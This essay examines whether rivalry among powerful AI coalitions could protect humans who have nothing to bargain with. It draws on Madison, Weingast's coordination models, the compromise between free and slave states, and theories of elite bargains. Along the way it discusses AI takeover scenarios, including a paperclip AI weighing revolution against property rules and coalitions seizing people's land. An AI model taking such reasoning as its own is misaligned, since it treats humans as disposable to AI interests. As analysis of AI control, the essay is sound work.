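# Whether a balance of power among many AI systems could protect humans as third parties

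## What is the proposal, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Several writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that humans could stay safe among powerful AI systems because those systems would keep one another in check. If several AI systems, or groups of them, had comparable power, each would have reason to restrain the others, and the rules they followed among themselves might also protect people who had no part in making them. The proposal draws on an old political idea that subjects have less to fear from a divided government than from a single ruler.

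Suppose three AI coalitions, A, B and C, together run most of the world's data centres, factories and armed forces, and are close in strength, with shares of, say, 36, 33 and 31 percent. A retired teacher has a house and its land, some shares in an electricity company and a pension. Employers once wanted the work of people like her, and governments wanted their taxes and votes. The coalitions want almost nothing from her or any other human, because their machines do the work and no human army could threaten them. Coalition A wants to build a substation where her house stands.

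The teacher is a bystander, or third party, because a bargain among powerful actors affects her but she is not a party to it and none of them needs her support. Her entitlements are the things she has a recognised claim to, including her house, shares, pension, bodily safety and any promised share of future income. A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no single actor can impose its will on the rest, because the others can combine against it. Coalition A is stronger than either B or C, but B and C together have 64 parts to its 36. If B and C, for reasons of their own rather than concern for the teacher, stopped A from seizing her house, she would have byproduct protection.

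An AI coalition here means a group of AI systems that act together toward shared or agreed ends. A million copies of one model count as one actor if they do not compete with each other, so we cannot infer the number of rival powers from the number of programs running.

All this concerns a possible future. In late 2026, companies still own and run AI systems. In *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) describe an industry in which established firms and startups announce one large general-purpose model after another. The models also have no property of their own to defend. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law so that AI systems can make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damages.

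The proposal assumes many AI systems because a balance of power could hardly exist under a single dominant one. Beren (2026) points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that if one AI controlled everything, anyone who still owned capital would keep it only as long as that AI allowed it. People who discuss wealth and investment after the transition to advanced AI are already assuming many independent agents that trade with one another.

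### Three hopes that are easy to run together

People who expect many AI systems to keep humans safe may be hoping for different things. Some hope that AI systems loyal to humans will defeat the disloyal ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a version of this view in 2015, saying that most humans are good and together contain the occasional Dr. Evil, and that likewise "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". Peterson, Miller and Duettmann quote him with approval in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. Beren adds that a high enough proportion of the AI systems must be aligned, meaning that they want what humans would have them want, and that attack must not be much easier than defence. If attack has a large advantage, one rogue system could do immense damage or take over before the others contained it.

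Others hope that humans will keep leverage, the ability to withhold something another actor needs or to harm it. Salib and Goldstein, for example, argue for AI rights. They expect that if AI systems could own things and make contracts, they and humans would make many small trades that benefit both, which would reduce the risk of catastrophic conflict between them. Comparative advantage supports a similar hope, since a party that is better at everything can still gain by specialising in one thing and buying the rest from others.

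Peterson and colleagues rely less on human skills, which they expect to have little or no economic value once machines generally surpass people. Humans would then need capital to offer in exchange. Peterson and colleagues therefore take up Inheritance Day, a scheme by the engineer K. Eric Drexler that would give everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. They would hold most of each share in trust and release it gradually, so that people with no experience of managing capital did not squander it. But owning an asteroid gives a person leverage only if somebody enforces property rights. Drexler himself said the scheme needs a defence that protects people from aggression and theft. Giving humans capital therefore does not settle who would make the powerful respect their ownership of it.

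In the balance-of-power proposal, rival AI systems restrain one another and humans benefit incidentally, so the proposal doesn't rely on loyalty or leverage. Guive Assadi presents one version in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), where he argues for integrating AI systems into the existing property system. He claims that once AI systems relied on it, they would not kill humans or steal from them, because doing so would undermine the whole property system, which would be extremely valuable to them.

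Small changes to the teacher's case show that these hopes depend on different conditions. If all three coalitions are indifferent to humans, no loyal system will help her, but B and C may still have reasons to stop A. If she has nothing to sell, trade will not protect her, but B and C may still have those same reasons. If A, B and C merge, byproduct protection disappears, although the merged power might treat her well if it happened to be loyal. Evidence that humans are useful, or that some AI systems have goodwill toward them, is therefore good news for humans but not evidence for byproduct protection. Testing for byproduct protection requires a case where the bystander has nothing to bargain with and none of the coalitions care about her.

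### Where the idea comes from

Later writers trace the idea to Drexler's remark that "AI systems can control AI systems". *Welcome New Players*, a Foresight Institute book chapter by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, dates the remark to 1988. But it comes from *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's book about nanotechnology, which was published in spring 1986 according to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded.

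People now use the remark more broadly than Drexler did in the book. He worried about replicators, tiny machines that could copy themselves and spread out of control or serve as weapons. He proposed "active shields", automated defences that would fight replicators roughly as white blood cells fight bacteria. To show that such a defence was possible, he listed others that work, including cells' defences against viruses, societies' use of police against criminals, and courts' defences against the power of other institutions. AI systems controlling AI systems was another item on that list.

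Drexler also assumed that a "leading force", probably under the control of a government or group of governments, would build the shields. He expected this force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage and, if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt, to use that advantage to make sure no opponent caught up. This is nearly the opposite of a balance of power. Earlier in the same chapter, though, he describes constitutional checks and balances as a way to make governments more reliable through diversity and redundancy, and he predicts of intelligent machines that "we will use them to check and balance one another". That prediction relies on humans to arrange the checks, but in the teacher's world humans no longer have the power to do so, and the machines have to keep checking one another without them.

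Peterson, Miller and Duettmann made the remark part of a strategy. In their earlier paper, they object to the plan of making sure that the first superhuman AI has the right goals, which they associate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that if humans will be able to constrain such a system at all, they should use that ability to set up many systems with checks and balances among them, rather than to make one system act in human interests.

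The later chapter gives two reasons to avoid a single dominant AI. The first is the risk of war before any AI becomes dominant. A nuclear-armed state that believed a rival was about to take over the world with AI would have an interest in destroying that rival first, even if nobody could build such an AI. The second is that an AI that did take over might have the wrong goals. Philosophers have always disagreed about values, and the technology may well arrive before they agree. Even an answer that suited humans might not apply to minds with a different design and history.

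The proposal is meant to avoid having to settle what goals AI systems should have. It describes civilisation as already a superintelligence, a network of people, institutions and programs that make requests of one another and increasingly deal by consent. This network has no overall goal, but dealing by consent tends to leave each participant better off by its own standards. New AI systems would join the network, where each could pursue any goal and the joint activity of the others would hold it in check. An agent that is small relative to the whole would also have a reason to uphold the framework of voluntary dealing, because it can use others' efforts for its own ends. One acknowledged limit is that the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can break down if one entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger.

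Consent needs some protection from force, which Peterson and colleagues propose to provide partly by technical means. They argue that an AI system's pursuit of resources does no harm while it can get them only through voluntary deals, but becomes a problem when it can take them without consent. They therefore favour software with mathematically proven security, reasoning that a valid proof holds however clever the attacker is, though they concede that such proofs assume the hardware is what its designers intended. Where AI systems can act on the physical world, they want the systems' machinery positioned so that each system keeps the others in check.

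Miller, Peterson and Duettmann take the US Constitution as their political model. In their view, its framers faced an alignment problem, since they had to build something far more powerful than any individual out of individuals whom nobody could trust with that much power. The framers gave each official the least power the job required and set institutions against one another, in keeping with James Madison's theory that government has to work without angels in office. The arrangement was slow, but the three writers count that in its favour, as a tradeoff that reduced more serious risks.

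Peterson and colleagues also admire the framers' modest aim, which was mainly to avoid tyranny rather than to devise a government that would serve everyone's interests perfectly. They call this approach "depessimizing" and recommend it for AI. They reason that there are a great many terrible futures, that a civilisation that merely avoided them would be doing extraordinarily well, and that the choice among the remaining futures matters much less. A designer who aims only to avoid the worst can also leave the hard questions of moral philosophy alone. The first design need not last for ever, because if a balance among many AI systems holds for long enough, later and more capable minds can build on it, as later generations built on the Constitution. They judge that the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years, and they take this as a sign that such efforts can succeed.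 They admit that the framers could draw on the history of politics and a long acquaintance with human nature, while designers of a balance among AI systems have much less to draw on.

The Foresight Institute chapter combines all three hopes. It quotes Altman on the good systems stopping the bad ones, appeals to comparative advantage, and relies on mutual restraint. It treats humans as members of the network with something to contribute to it. Combining the hopes makes the position sturdier in one respect, because one hope might hold where another failed. But it also makes it hard to tell what mutual restraint alone would achieve for someone in the teacher's position.

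### The five premises

With loyalty and leverage set aside, the argument needs five premises:

1. Several AI systems or coalitions of comparable power remain rivals.
2. Since none of them can dominate, they settle on rules that protect holdings.
3. Those rules cover humans.
4. If one of them breaches the rules against a human, the others punish it.
5. The rules keep their content over time.

The AI systems' power can be comparable, as premise 1 requires, without being equal. Beren imagines a leading AI that could beat any one of its rivals but not several at once. The rivals can see it growing and combine to contain it, and over time the AI systems form coalitions of roughly equal strength. Premise 1 also requires this balance to last. The premise would become false if A grew stronger than B and C combined, or if all three began to act as one.

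The reasoning behind premise 2 is that fighting is costly and none of the three can expect to win outright, so each does better under a rule that lets all of them keep what they have. Such a rule is self-enforcing if following it is in each powerful actor's own interest, given what the others will do. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi applies this reasoning to a stock example of an AI with alien goals, one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. This AI would compare how many paperclips it could expect from revolution and from taking part in the property system, allowing for risk. He argues that where there are many AI systems and none can carry out a revolution alone, taking part is the better choice, even for an AI that doesn't value property for its own sake.

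Premise 3 is that the coalitions adopt a property rule wide enough to include the teacher. They might agree to respect the holdings of every registered owner, which would formally protect her house. They might instead agree to respect only the holdings of A, B and C. Assadi mentions narrow rules of this sort among the alternatives, including property rights reserved for entities with a superhuman ability to coordinate. Human elites have sometimes extended their own rights to outsiders, and the social scientists Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast set out to explain why.

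Now suppose that the wide rule is in force. If A took the teacher's house anyway, she could not punish A herself. Under premise 4, B and C would do so on her behalf, by cutting off trade, seizing something of A's or using force, even though they had lost nothing directly. A expects this and so leaves her alone.

Premise 5 concerns the content of the rules, which can change even if their names don't. A, B and C could keep enforcing something called property for a century while redefining who may own land or what a pension fund owes. The argument works only if the protection the teacher has at the start survives every later revision, for as long as she or her heirs have anything to protect.

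The first two premises do not mention humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, grants both premises for the sake of argument. It supposes that distinct AI systems coordinate to enforce something like property rights and a rule of law among themselves, then raises the question of whether humans might be safe. The answer depends on premises 3, 4 and 5.

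## Why are written guarantees not enough, and whom do checks and balances protect?

According to premise 2, rivals who cannot dominate one another will settle on rules that protect holdings. Coalitions A, B and C could easily write such rules down, but it is harder to explain why A would follow them when it wanted something that belonged to B, let alone when it wanted the teacher's land. James Madison worked on much the same problem in 1787 and 1788 while defending the proposed US Constitution.

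### Parchment and ambition

Madison made his case in the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay to win ratification. In the 47th essay, he defined tyranny as legislative, executive and judicial power gathered in the same hands. A constitution can explicitly forbid this, but he argued in the 48th that writing each department's limits on parchment would not stop one from encroaching on the others. A parchment barrier is a written limit on power that nobody has both the means and the motive to enforce.

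Madison thought the same of bills of rights. In October 1788 he told Thomas Jefferson that overbearing majorities in every state had repeatedly violated these bills, which failed when people needed them most. He wrote that if a rebellion alarmed the public as well as the government, and both wanted to suspend habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention), "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure".

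The legal scholar Daryl Levinson reconstructs Madison's reasoning in *Parchment and Politics* (2011). Madison assumed that the majority held the real power in society. If officials betray the majority, a bill of rights can do some good, because a visible breach alerts people who are strong enough to remove the officials. If the majority itself wants to rob a minority, there is nobody stronger to alert. Likewise, a charter of human property rights would restrain coalition A only if a breach led B and C to act against A.

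Madison proposed relying on rivalry instead. In the 51st essay he wanted the people who ran each department to have personal motives for defending its powers, so that ambition would counteract ambition. A president who wants to stay powerful resists a legislature that tries to absorb his office. Even if he doesn't care about the citizens, his resistance helps protect them from a legislature with unlimited power. This byproduct protection is the part of Madison's thinking that people have in mind when they propose checks and balances among AI systems.

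He made a separate argument about factions, groups of citizens whose shared interest or passion sets them against the rights of others. In the tenth essay he reasoned that a large republic contains more factions than a small one, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for violating other people's rights. If it does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. The 51st essay compares this with religion, where having many sects protects each one from the rest.

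In a legislature of 100 members split into five factions of 20, passing a law takes 51 votes, so at least three factions must agree. Two factions might want to seize the property of another, but they would need a third partner, and next year they may need the targeted faction's votes on something else. As Levinson describes it, Madison hoped for a structure in which minorities could protect themselves with help from political allies. As late as 1829, Madison still said that the structure of government had to give a minority some "defensive authority".

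So Madison's minorities were voters whom others might want in a coalition, which the teacher is not. Madison's scheme offered no comparable protection to the many people of his time who had no vote. Wallis and North point out that even rules that apply equally to all citizens are not universal, because some people in a society are not citizens.

Madison's republic also required a faction to assemble a majority before it could lawfully take a minority's property, so disagreement among the powerful was enough to block it. Coalition A, by contrast, can send its machines to the teacher's house without anyone's consent. Disagreement between A, B and C does not stop that, and she is safe only if B and C make the effort to intervene. Division would protect her with less effort from B and C if the coalitions had agreed to a system in which none could take land without the others' consent, but that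 leaves open what would keep the system in place.

### Why the structure should outlast the right

Madison's design works only if officials want to defend the powers of their offices and the arrangement that gives them those powers lasts. Levinson finds that Madison did not explain why either condition would hold.

Officials usually care more about getting policies through than about the standing of the institution they work in. Louis Michael Seidman, reviewing the article for the legal journal Jotwell, gives the example of a Democrat in Congress who agreed with President Obama and so might have been glad to delegate congressional power to him. Madison also didn't explain why the branches would compete when they could collude.

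The second condition leads to a regress. A group powerful enough to ignore a right can presumably also ignore the court that is supposed to enforce it, or the election that chose the legislature. The usual answer is to add another guardian, but the group could ignore that one too. For example, after the Federalist Party lost the election of 1800, it tried to keep power through the judiciary. Jefferson's Republicans repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission. An AI tribunal for human claims would face the same problem, since a coalition willing to take the teacher's house would have no obvious reason to obey the tribunal.

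Yet many institutions do last, including some that frustrate powerful people. Levinson gathers several mechanisms from the social sciences that could explain it.

Coordination is one thing that can keep a political arrangement in place. People benefit when everyone drives on the same side of the road, whichever side it is. They can also benefit from having a settled way to resolve political disputes, even when they dislike the results. The losers of an election may accept defeat because the alternative is civil war. The existing arrangement is safer the more damage a fight would do and the harder it would be to agree on a replacement.

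Reciprocity works when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. For example, two political parties that expect to alternate in office may each leave the courts alone while in power so that the other will do the same. Such cooperation requires large long-term gains, and both parties must care enough about the future, be able to tell what counts as cheating, and see no fixed end to their dealings.

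Institutions also become harder to remove as people adapt to them. Advocacy groups that have spent years building legal expertise have a stake in courts that make policy, and parties that grew up under one electoral system resist switching to another. Institutions can also create their own supporters. The American tax deduction for mortgage interest produced a large group of homeowners who, backed by lenders, are determined and able to keep it. Opposition can also shrink. When a town bans smoking, some smokers quit and some move away, so support for the ban rises. People also get used to existing institutions, until they no longer experience them as a constraint or even as a choice.

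These mechanisms could entrench rights as well as institutions, so they don't explain why structures should last longer than rights. Levinson tentatively suggests that the difference is that a decision-making structure produces many decisions whose results nobody can fully predict. He imagines a university faculty too divided to agree on any single appointment. Its members might still accept the choices of an appointments committee, because perpetual fighting would hurt them all and each side expects to win some of the time. A group that loses one decision has a reason to keep the committee because it may win a later one, while a fixed policy would make it lose every time. Levinson doesn't claim this always holds, since people can sometimes bundle policies together without creating an institution.

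This makes premise 2 fairly credible for A, B and C. They could hurt one another badly, they expect to meet again, and over time they would build a great deal around whatever rules they adopted. The teacher is less well protected. Parties coordinate to avoid a fight with others who are able to fight, and they reciprocate with those who can return favours. Homeowners defend their tax deduction with votes and money, neither of which would count for much in her world. Habit could still protect her, because people may go on respecting an old claim without asking whether its holder is strong. But Levinson's evidence about habit comes from human psychology, and AI systems able to reconsider their arrangements from scratch might not share that psychology.

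Seidman draws a more radical conclusion than Levinson. If coordination, reciprocity and vested interests hold a political order together, he argues, they would do so with or without a constitution, and the duty to obey one is a myth. He allows that a text can sometimes be a focal point, something everyone looks to when deciding how to act. On his view, B and C might use a clause protecting humans to decide when to act, but the clause would not give them a reason to act.

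The legal scholar Josh Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replies that Levinson has left out political morality. He argues that some of our commitment to constitutions comes from a felt obligation to be ruled by the community's judgment of the public good, an argument that draws on Aristotle, whose account of political morality influenced the framers. He may well be right about human politics, since officials do sometimes accept limits they could evade. If AI coalitions felt a similar obligation toward humans, it could protect the teacher, but she would be relying on their goodwill, which the balance-of-power argument is meant to do without. And an obligation to follow the community's judgment helps her only if the community counts her as a member or decides in her favour.

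### A sovereign and two groups of citizens

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast asked when a ruler will respect citizens' rights. He treated policing those rights as a coordination problem among the citizens.

A sovereign needs the support of at least one of two groups, say merchants and farmers, to stay in power. She can leave both alone or take property from one or both. Each group then chooses whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. She falls if both resist, but if only one does, she survives and that group has wasted its effort.

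Some numbers make the incentives visible (they are for illustration and are not Weingast's). Each group has 10 a year if the sovereign leaves it alone. She earns 5 a year from ordinary rule. A seizure costs its victim 4 and brings her 3, the rest being lost along the way. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the seizure fails and the sovereign gets nothing. Suppose she takes from the farmers:

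| Who resists | Sovereign | Merchants | Farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Farmers only | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Merchants only | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The farmers gain from resisting only if the merchants join them. They end up with 9 if both groups resist, 6 if they submit and 5 if they resist alone. The merchants have lost nothing so far, and whatever the farmers do, the merchants are better off by 1 if they don't resist. If the three parties met only once, the merchants would not resist, the farmers would submit and the sovereign would keep what it took from the farmers.

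Now let them meet every year, with a new sovereign taking over whenever one falls. Suppose the groups expect each other to resist any seizure from either of them. Suppose they also expect that a group which fails to help will get no help itself, so that the sovereign will take from it every year afterwards. Merchants who stay at home then get 10 this year and 6 in each later year. Merchants who turn out get 9 this year and 10 in each later year. Staying at home gains them 1 once and loses them 4 a year from then on. If they value next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, and discount later years at the same rate, turning out pays as long as

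4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/5.

Even quite impatient merchants will therefore help, and the sovereign foresees this and takes nothing. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. The limit on the sovereign is self-enforcing, with nobody above the three parties to impose it. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Weingast and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield likewise trace law to coordinated punishment by ordinary people, not simply to a government able to enforce its own rules. This matters for A, B and C because they would have no government above them either.

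The same numbers also allow a much worse equilibrium. The sovereign takes from the farmers every year, and everyone expects the merchants not to resist. She gets 8, the merchants 10 and the farmers 6. Farmers who resisted alone would fall to 5, merchants who resisted alone would fall to 9, and the sovereign would get only 5 if she stopped. She doesn't take from the merchants too, because each group would then expect the other to resist and would do better by joining in. So this arrangement is as stable as the one in which she respects everybody. The merchants get 10 a year in both, so they have little reason to work for a change.

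Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each group expects of the other. Weingast notes that differences between the groups make the problem hard for them to solve on their own. A constitution or a pact can help by settling in advance what counts as an abuse, so that both groups react to the same event. He applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which leading Whigs and Tories combined against James II. The settlement that followed set written limits on the monarch, backed by men who had just shown that they could remove a king.

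A balance of power among AI coalitions could lead to either outcome. B and C together can stop A from plundering C. But B may decide not to help, and if everyone expects that, C will keep losing. When rivals have comparable power, rules that protect all of them are possible. Premise 2 goes further and assumes that the rivals will arrive at such rules.

### People whose resistance costs nothing

The game can include a third group, pensioners, who also have 10 a year. A seizure costs them 4 and brings the sovereign 3, as before. But she loses nothing if they resist, and their resistance never helps the other groups remove her from power.

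In the equilibrium where merchants and farmers defend each other, the sovereign leaves both alone and takes from the pensioners. That leaves her with 8, the merchants and farmers with 10 each, and the pensioners with 6. The merchants and farmers could depose her, losing 1 each, but their pact doesn't require it. Merchants help farmers because they may one day need the farmers' help, and they will never need the pensioners'. In the worse equilibrium, the sovereign takes from both the farmers and the pensioners and ends up with 11.

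The merchants and farmers could adopt a wider rule and treat a seizure from the pensioners as an attack on the pact. If each group expected the pact to collapse if it failed to defend the pensioners, the calculation above would again favor defending them. As long as the sovereign believed the groups would follow the rule, she would leave the pensioners alone and no defense would be needed. So the model does not rule out byproduct protection for people with no power.

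But if she does test it, the merchants and farmers have to spend 1 each on people who can't repay them, and both groups would do better to allow this one seizure and keep the pact for themselves. She could get them to agree sooner by offering each group part of the proceeds. Whether they can drop the pensioners safely depends on how closely the wider rule is tied to the rest. *Logic of Commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, describes how such a tie could hold. Citizens may keep enforcing a law that runs against their interests, because abandoning the legal system whenever it is inconvenient would make it harder to rely on one another when they need to. That would help the pensioners only if leaving them out made merchants and farmers doubt each other. It may not, because both groups can easily tell who is able to resist, and they know that they both are.

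Most rulers in history have also depended on people to carry out their orders, which gave the weak some indirect protection. Dragu and Polborn (2013) model a ruler whose administrators can put less effort into illegal policies. He may then prefer a legal policy that they carry out well to an illegal one he likes better but they carry out badly. This protection also depends on coordination, since how much the ruler loses by breaking the law depends on what the administrators do together. It might disappear altogether under coalition A, which would give the order to clear the teacher's house to machines that shared its goals.

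Humans also could not rely on their past usefulness for protection. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) examines a ruler's temptation to ignore the claims of past supporters once he has defeated his rivals. Those supporters had leverage while the contest lasted. People who built or financed the AI systems might likewise lose the leverage behind their claims.

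### Free states and slave states

A working balance of power can harm bystanders as well as neglect them, because the holdings it protects may be claims over those bystanders. *Institutions and Political Commitment* (Weingast, 2002), a draft book whose main argument was published in 1998, describes such a balance between the free and slave states of the early United States.

He starts from the claim that slaveholding states would not have taken part in the union unless it protected their property in slaves. The Constitution did so in many ways. It left property law, including the law of slavery, to the states. The Fifth Amendment required compensation for property that the government took, and the clause on direct taxes prevented Congress from destroying slavery by taxing only slaves. The fugitive slave clause let the national government pass laws to return people who escaped. The three-fifths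 clause counted each slave as three-fifths of a person when Congress allotted seats in the House of Representatives, so enslaved people increased the voting strength of the states that enslaved them.

Weingast argues that all these clauses could not have held off a determined antislavery coalition. They were what Madison called "parchment barriers", limits that exist only on paper. Weingast thinks they had force because of an informal rule that the North and South should have equal numbers of states, and therefore of senators. Each had eight states by 1796, and from then until 1850 Congress admitted new ones in pairs. Since a national law needed the Senate's approval, each section had a veto. Attacks on slavery in Congress could not succeed, and most Northern politicians avoided them because they hurt them politically and achieved little.

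The arrangement worked for both North and South. Neither could impose its will through Congress, both kept to the arrangement for decades, and slaveholders could rely on the national government to leave their property alone. Enslaved people were third parties with no say in the bargain, though it affected them more than anyone. It protected slaveholders' claims to own them and committed Northern officials to help return those who reached a free state. The rivalry between the two sections led neither to protect enslaved people's claims to liberty or to the product of their work.

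The comparison with AI coalitions is limited because slaveholders wanted enslaved people's labour, whereas the coalitions would want the teacher's land and have no use for her. Weingast's explanation of why the union held together is also only one interpretation, and he calls his manuscript incomplete and in places tentative. But even if the Senate deserves less credit than he gives it, two rival powers checked each other for more than half a century while millions of people under their joint government had almost no enforceable rights.

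The balance failed when the conditions behind it changed. Heavy immigration from the mid-1840s made the North grow faster than the South. The cotton boom raised the price of slaves until slavery no longer paid in the West, which left the South without new slave states to pair with free ones. Democratic leaders tried and failed to restore parity by admitting Kansas as a slave state. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, but he could not bind the next president. Slaveholders who had relied on a veto now had only his promise, and eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

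Weingast concludes from this that successful constitutions limit what is at stake in politics and "protect interests with the power to disrupt the constitution". Slaveholders had that power, and they used it when the protection lapsed. Enslaved people gained their freedom after the balance between North and South had broken down, through the war that followed. The Thirteenth Amendment then wrote abolition into the Constitution.

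## Why have elites ever extended their rights to people outside their bargain?

Abolition in the United States came about because a bargain collapsed, but premise 3 requires the powerful to keep their bargain and extend it to people who had no part in making it. A few societies have done this. North, Wallis and Weingast, in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), count perhaps 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's people, as open access orders, where anyone who meets impersonal requirements may start a company, a party or a church and compete with existing ones. Some form of privilege governs the rest of the world, and governed every country before about 1800.

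### How privilege keeps the peace

The theory in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006) starts with two armed lords who live near each other. Neither can safely disarm, because the other might kill him. But they can stop fighting if each recognises the other's control of his own land, workers and capital. Peace makes all of these more productive, and each lord would lose the extra income if fighting resumed. Economists call such income a rent, which is the amount an asset earns above the minimum its owner would accept for using it that way.

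In an invented example, two lords each collect 10 a year in peace, while war would cut the combined 20 to 12 and give it all to the winner. A lord with an even chance of winning expects 6 from war, so he keeps the peace. He would gain from war only if his chance of winning were above five in six, so peace can hold even if one lord is stronger. Now suppose newcomers compete with the lords until each lord collects only 5. A lord with an even chance of driving everyone out and taking the 12 still expects 6 from war, so he fights. The lords therefore keep competitors out. North and colleagues add that a lord would do better to conquer if he could be sure of facing no new rival after winning, but they assume that a new rival always appears.

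The lords then hand out other privileges. One man gets the sole right to trade across the border, another gets control of worship, and each supports the lords because his income depends on them. North and colleagues call this group the dominant coalition and the society it governs a natural state, or limited access order. One of the coalition's most valuable privileges is the right to form an organisation whose contracts it will enforce.

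In the World Bank paper *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) include in the coalition everyone with enough access to violence to create disorder on their own. Each new member makes the coalition stronger but leaves less rent for the others, so members have a reason to stop admitting people long before everybody is included. If a new technology or a change in trade alters who could create disorder, the members have to renegotiate, and sometimes they fight.

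On this account, property law begins as a statement of what coalition members will let one another keep. That fits premise 2 well, but it gives the teacher no protection. North and colleagues warn that whatever the constitution of a natural state says, "non-elites cannot credibly accept promises by the state to protect their rights". Non-elites can't threaten the coalition, because its survival does not depend on their support.

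People without secure rights protect themselves by investing less in land and skills, working slowly, hiding what they produce, and attaching themselves to a patron. These responses reduce output for their rulers or bring a patron followers, so the powerful sometimes have reason to offer better terms. Coalition A gets no work from the teacher, so it would not be affected if she worked less.

### What treating everyone the same requires

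Wallis (2011), in *Politics, Economics, and Violence*, distinguishes two kinds of rule that people often confuse. Both let strangers deal with each other, but an impersonal rule applies to everyone in the same way, while the effect of what he calls an anonymous rule depends on the group each person belongs to.

One example comes from the economic historian Avner Greif's work on medieval trade. If someone in Hamburg cheated a merchant from Genoa, the Genoese guild would seize the property of Hamburg merchants in Genoa, and Hamburg's guild would do the same for its own members. The two traders did not have to know each other, because each could tell which guild backed the other. A trader without a guild did not have this protection.

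Coalition B might likewise register the teacher as one of its clients and retaliate if A took her house. This would protect her, but only while B wanted clients, and B could trade her away for something it wanted more.

Wallis argues that natural states can enforce anonymous rules but not impersonal ones. Special privileges hold the dominant coalition together, and an impersonal rule, by treating all members alike, would abolish the incomes that keep them from fighting. Even a strong government could not impose such a rule without endangering the peace. He adds that an outside party can enforce an agreement only if there are at least two organisations, since with only one there is nobody else to call on. Rivalry between organisations therefore helps make rules possible but does not determine whom the rules cover.

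In two unfinished drafts, Wallis and North explain in more detail what treating everyone the same would require. *Coordination and Coercion* (2013) requires that people know the rule and can see officials enforcing it regardless of who the parties are. A law worded for everybody fails this test if judges excuse the powerful. A coalition whose rules treat its own members unequally also cannot credibly promise to treat outsiders alike. Equality among A, B and C would therefore have to come before equality for the teacher. Even then, the rule might leave her out, as a rule that covers only citizens leaves out foreigners.

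### The doorstep conditions

In their book chapter *The Transition from Limited to Open Access Orders*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2009) argue that societies that widened rights did so in two steps. Members of the dominant coalition first stopped basing their dealings with one another on personal standing, and later extended the new arrangements to more of the population. Three "doorstep conditions" make this possible but not inevitable.

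One is the rule of law for elites. Courts must apply the law to them without bias, although the law itself may be unfair. It can favor earls over merchants as long as it treats all earls the same.

Elites also need organisations that outlive their members and whose promises bind later leaders. The Roman Empire had institutions that lasted for centuries, but a new emperor could cancel his predecessor's agreements, and some killed their predecessor's chosen heir. Lenders to medieval kings ran a similar risk. North and colleagues conclude that the state itself has to become perpetual in this sense, because otherwise it cannot promise to uphold a company's contracts after a change of ruler. A coalition of AI systems might run for centuries and still not meet this condition, if each new version of its models could abandon agreements made by earlier versions.

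The remaining condition is consolidated control of the military. A single organisation under political direction must command all the armed forces, the coalition must agree on when it may use them, and members without soldiers must be strong enough to punish abuse, for example by cutting off money. North and colleagues consider this the hardest condition to meet. Tyranny is likely if one faction captures the army.

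This is a difficulty for the balance-of-power proposal, because premise 1 relies on A, B and C having their own armed forces, as the great lords of a natural state do. In the theory, scattered armed force hinders impersonal dealing because people without weapons have to depend on armed people for protection. To meet the condition, the three coalitions would have to put their forces under a common command that none of them could capture. The balance between them would then depend on an institution rather than on their separate strength.

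Wallis and North later changed their minds about the order of events. In *Leviathan Denied* (2014), they argue that elites let a government coerce them because they gain from having it enforce common rules, so the government's monopoly of force results from coordination rather than preceding it. One of their examples is divorce law, which supplies a fallback that couples can avoid by reaching their own agreement. Couples can bargain more easily if they know the fallback applies to everyone alike. If this is right, A, B and C could begin to build impersonal rules while still armed, provided the gains to them were large enough.

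### Why elites took the second step

North, Wallis and Weingast (2009) argue in *The Transition Proper* that elites turn their privileges into rights because other elites are the greatest threat to those privileges. Elites in eighteenth-century Britain had good reason to fear each other. Viscount Bolingbroke, a minister under Queen Anne, tried to fill government jobs with his fellow Tories, and his Whig rival Robert Walpole spent time in prison. When George I brought the Whigs back to power, Walpole had Bolingbroke impeached, and Bolingbroke lost his title and estate.

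Walpole later managed Parliament with government jobs, pensions and economic favours. In 1719 the government owed £18 million of its £50 million debt to three privileged companies, whose shareholders in Parliament had good reason to support it. Bolingbroke and others feared that whoever controlled such favours would destroy Parliament's independence. Because a faction could take privileges from its rivals as easily as it gave them to its friends, a right that all members of the elite shared was safer for each of them.

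North and colleagues argue that elites extend rights beyond the elite because they gain from it, and doubt that elites ever really give anything up. If more people can use the courts, members of the elite have more people to make contracts with. If the law protects small shareholders, a company can sell its shares to strangers. Elites on the doorstep already have courts and lasting organisations, so they give up little by letting in a few more people. Each step has to benefit the coalition at the time, but nobody needs to intend the final result.

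Business corporations in the American states are their most useful case. Around 1800, people who wanted to form one generally needed a special charter, an act of the state legislature for that group alone. A charter let the owners act in law as a single lasting body, and sometimes it restricted their competitors. Legislatures often granted charters in return for a public service.

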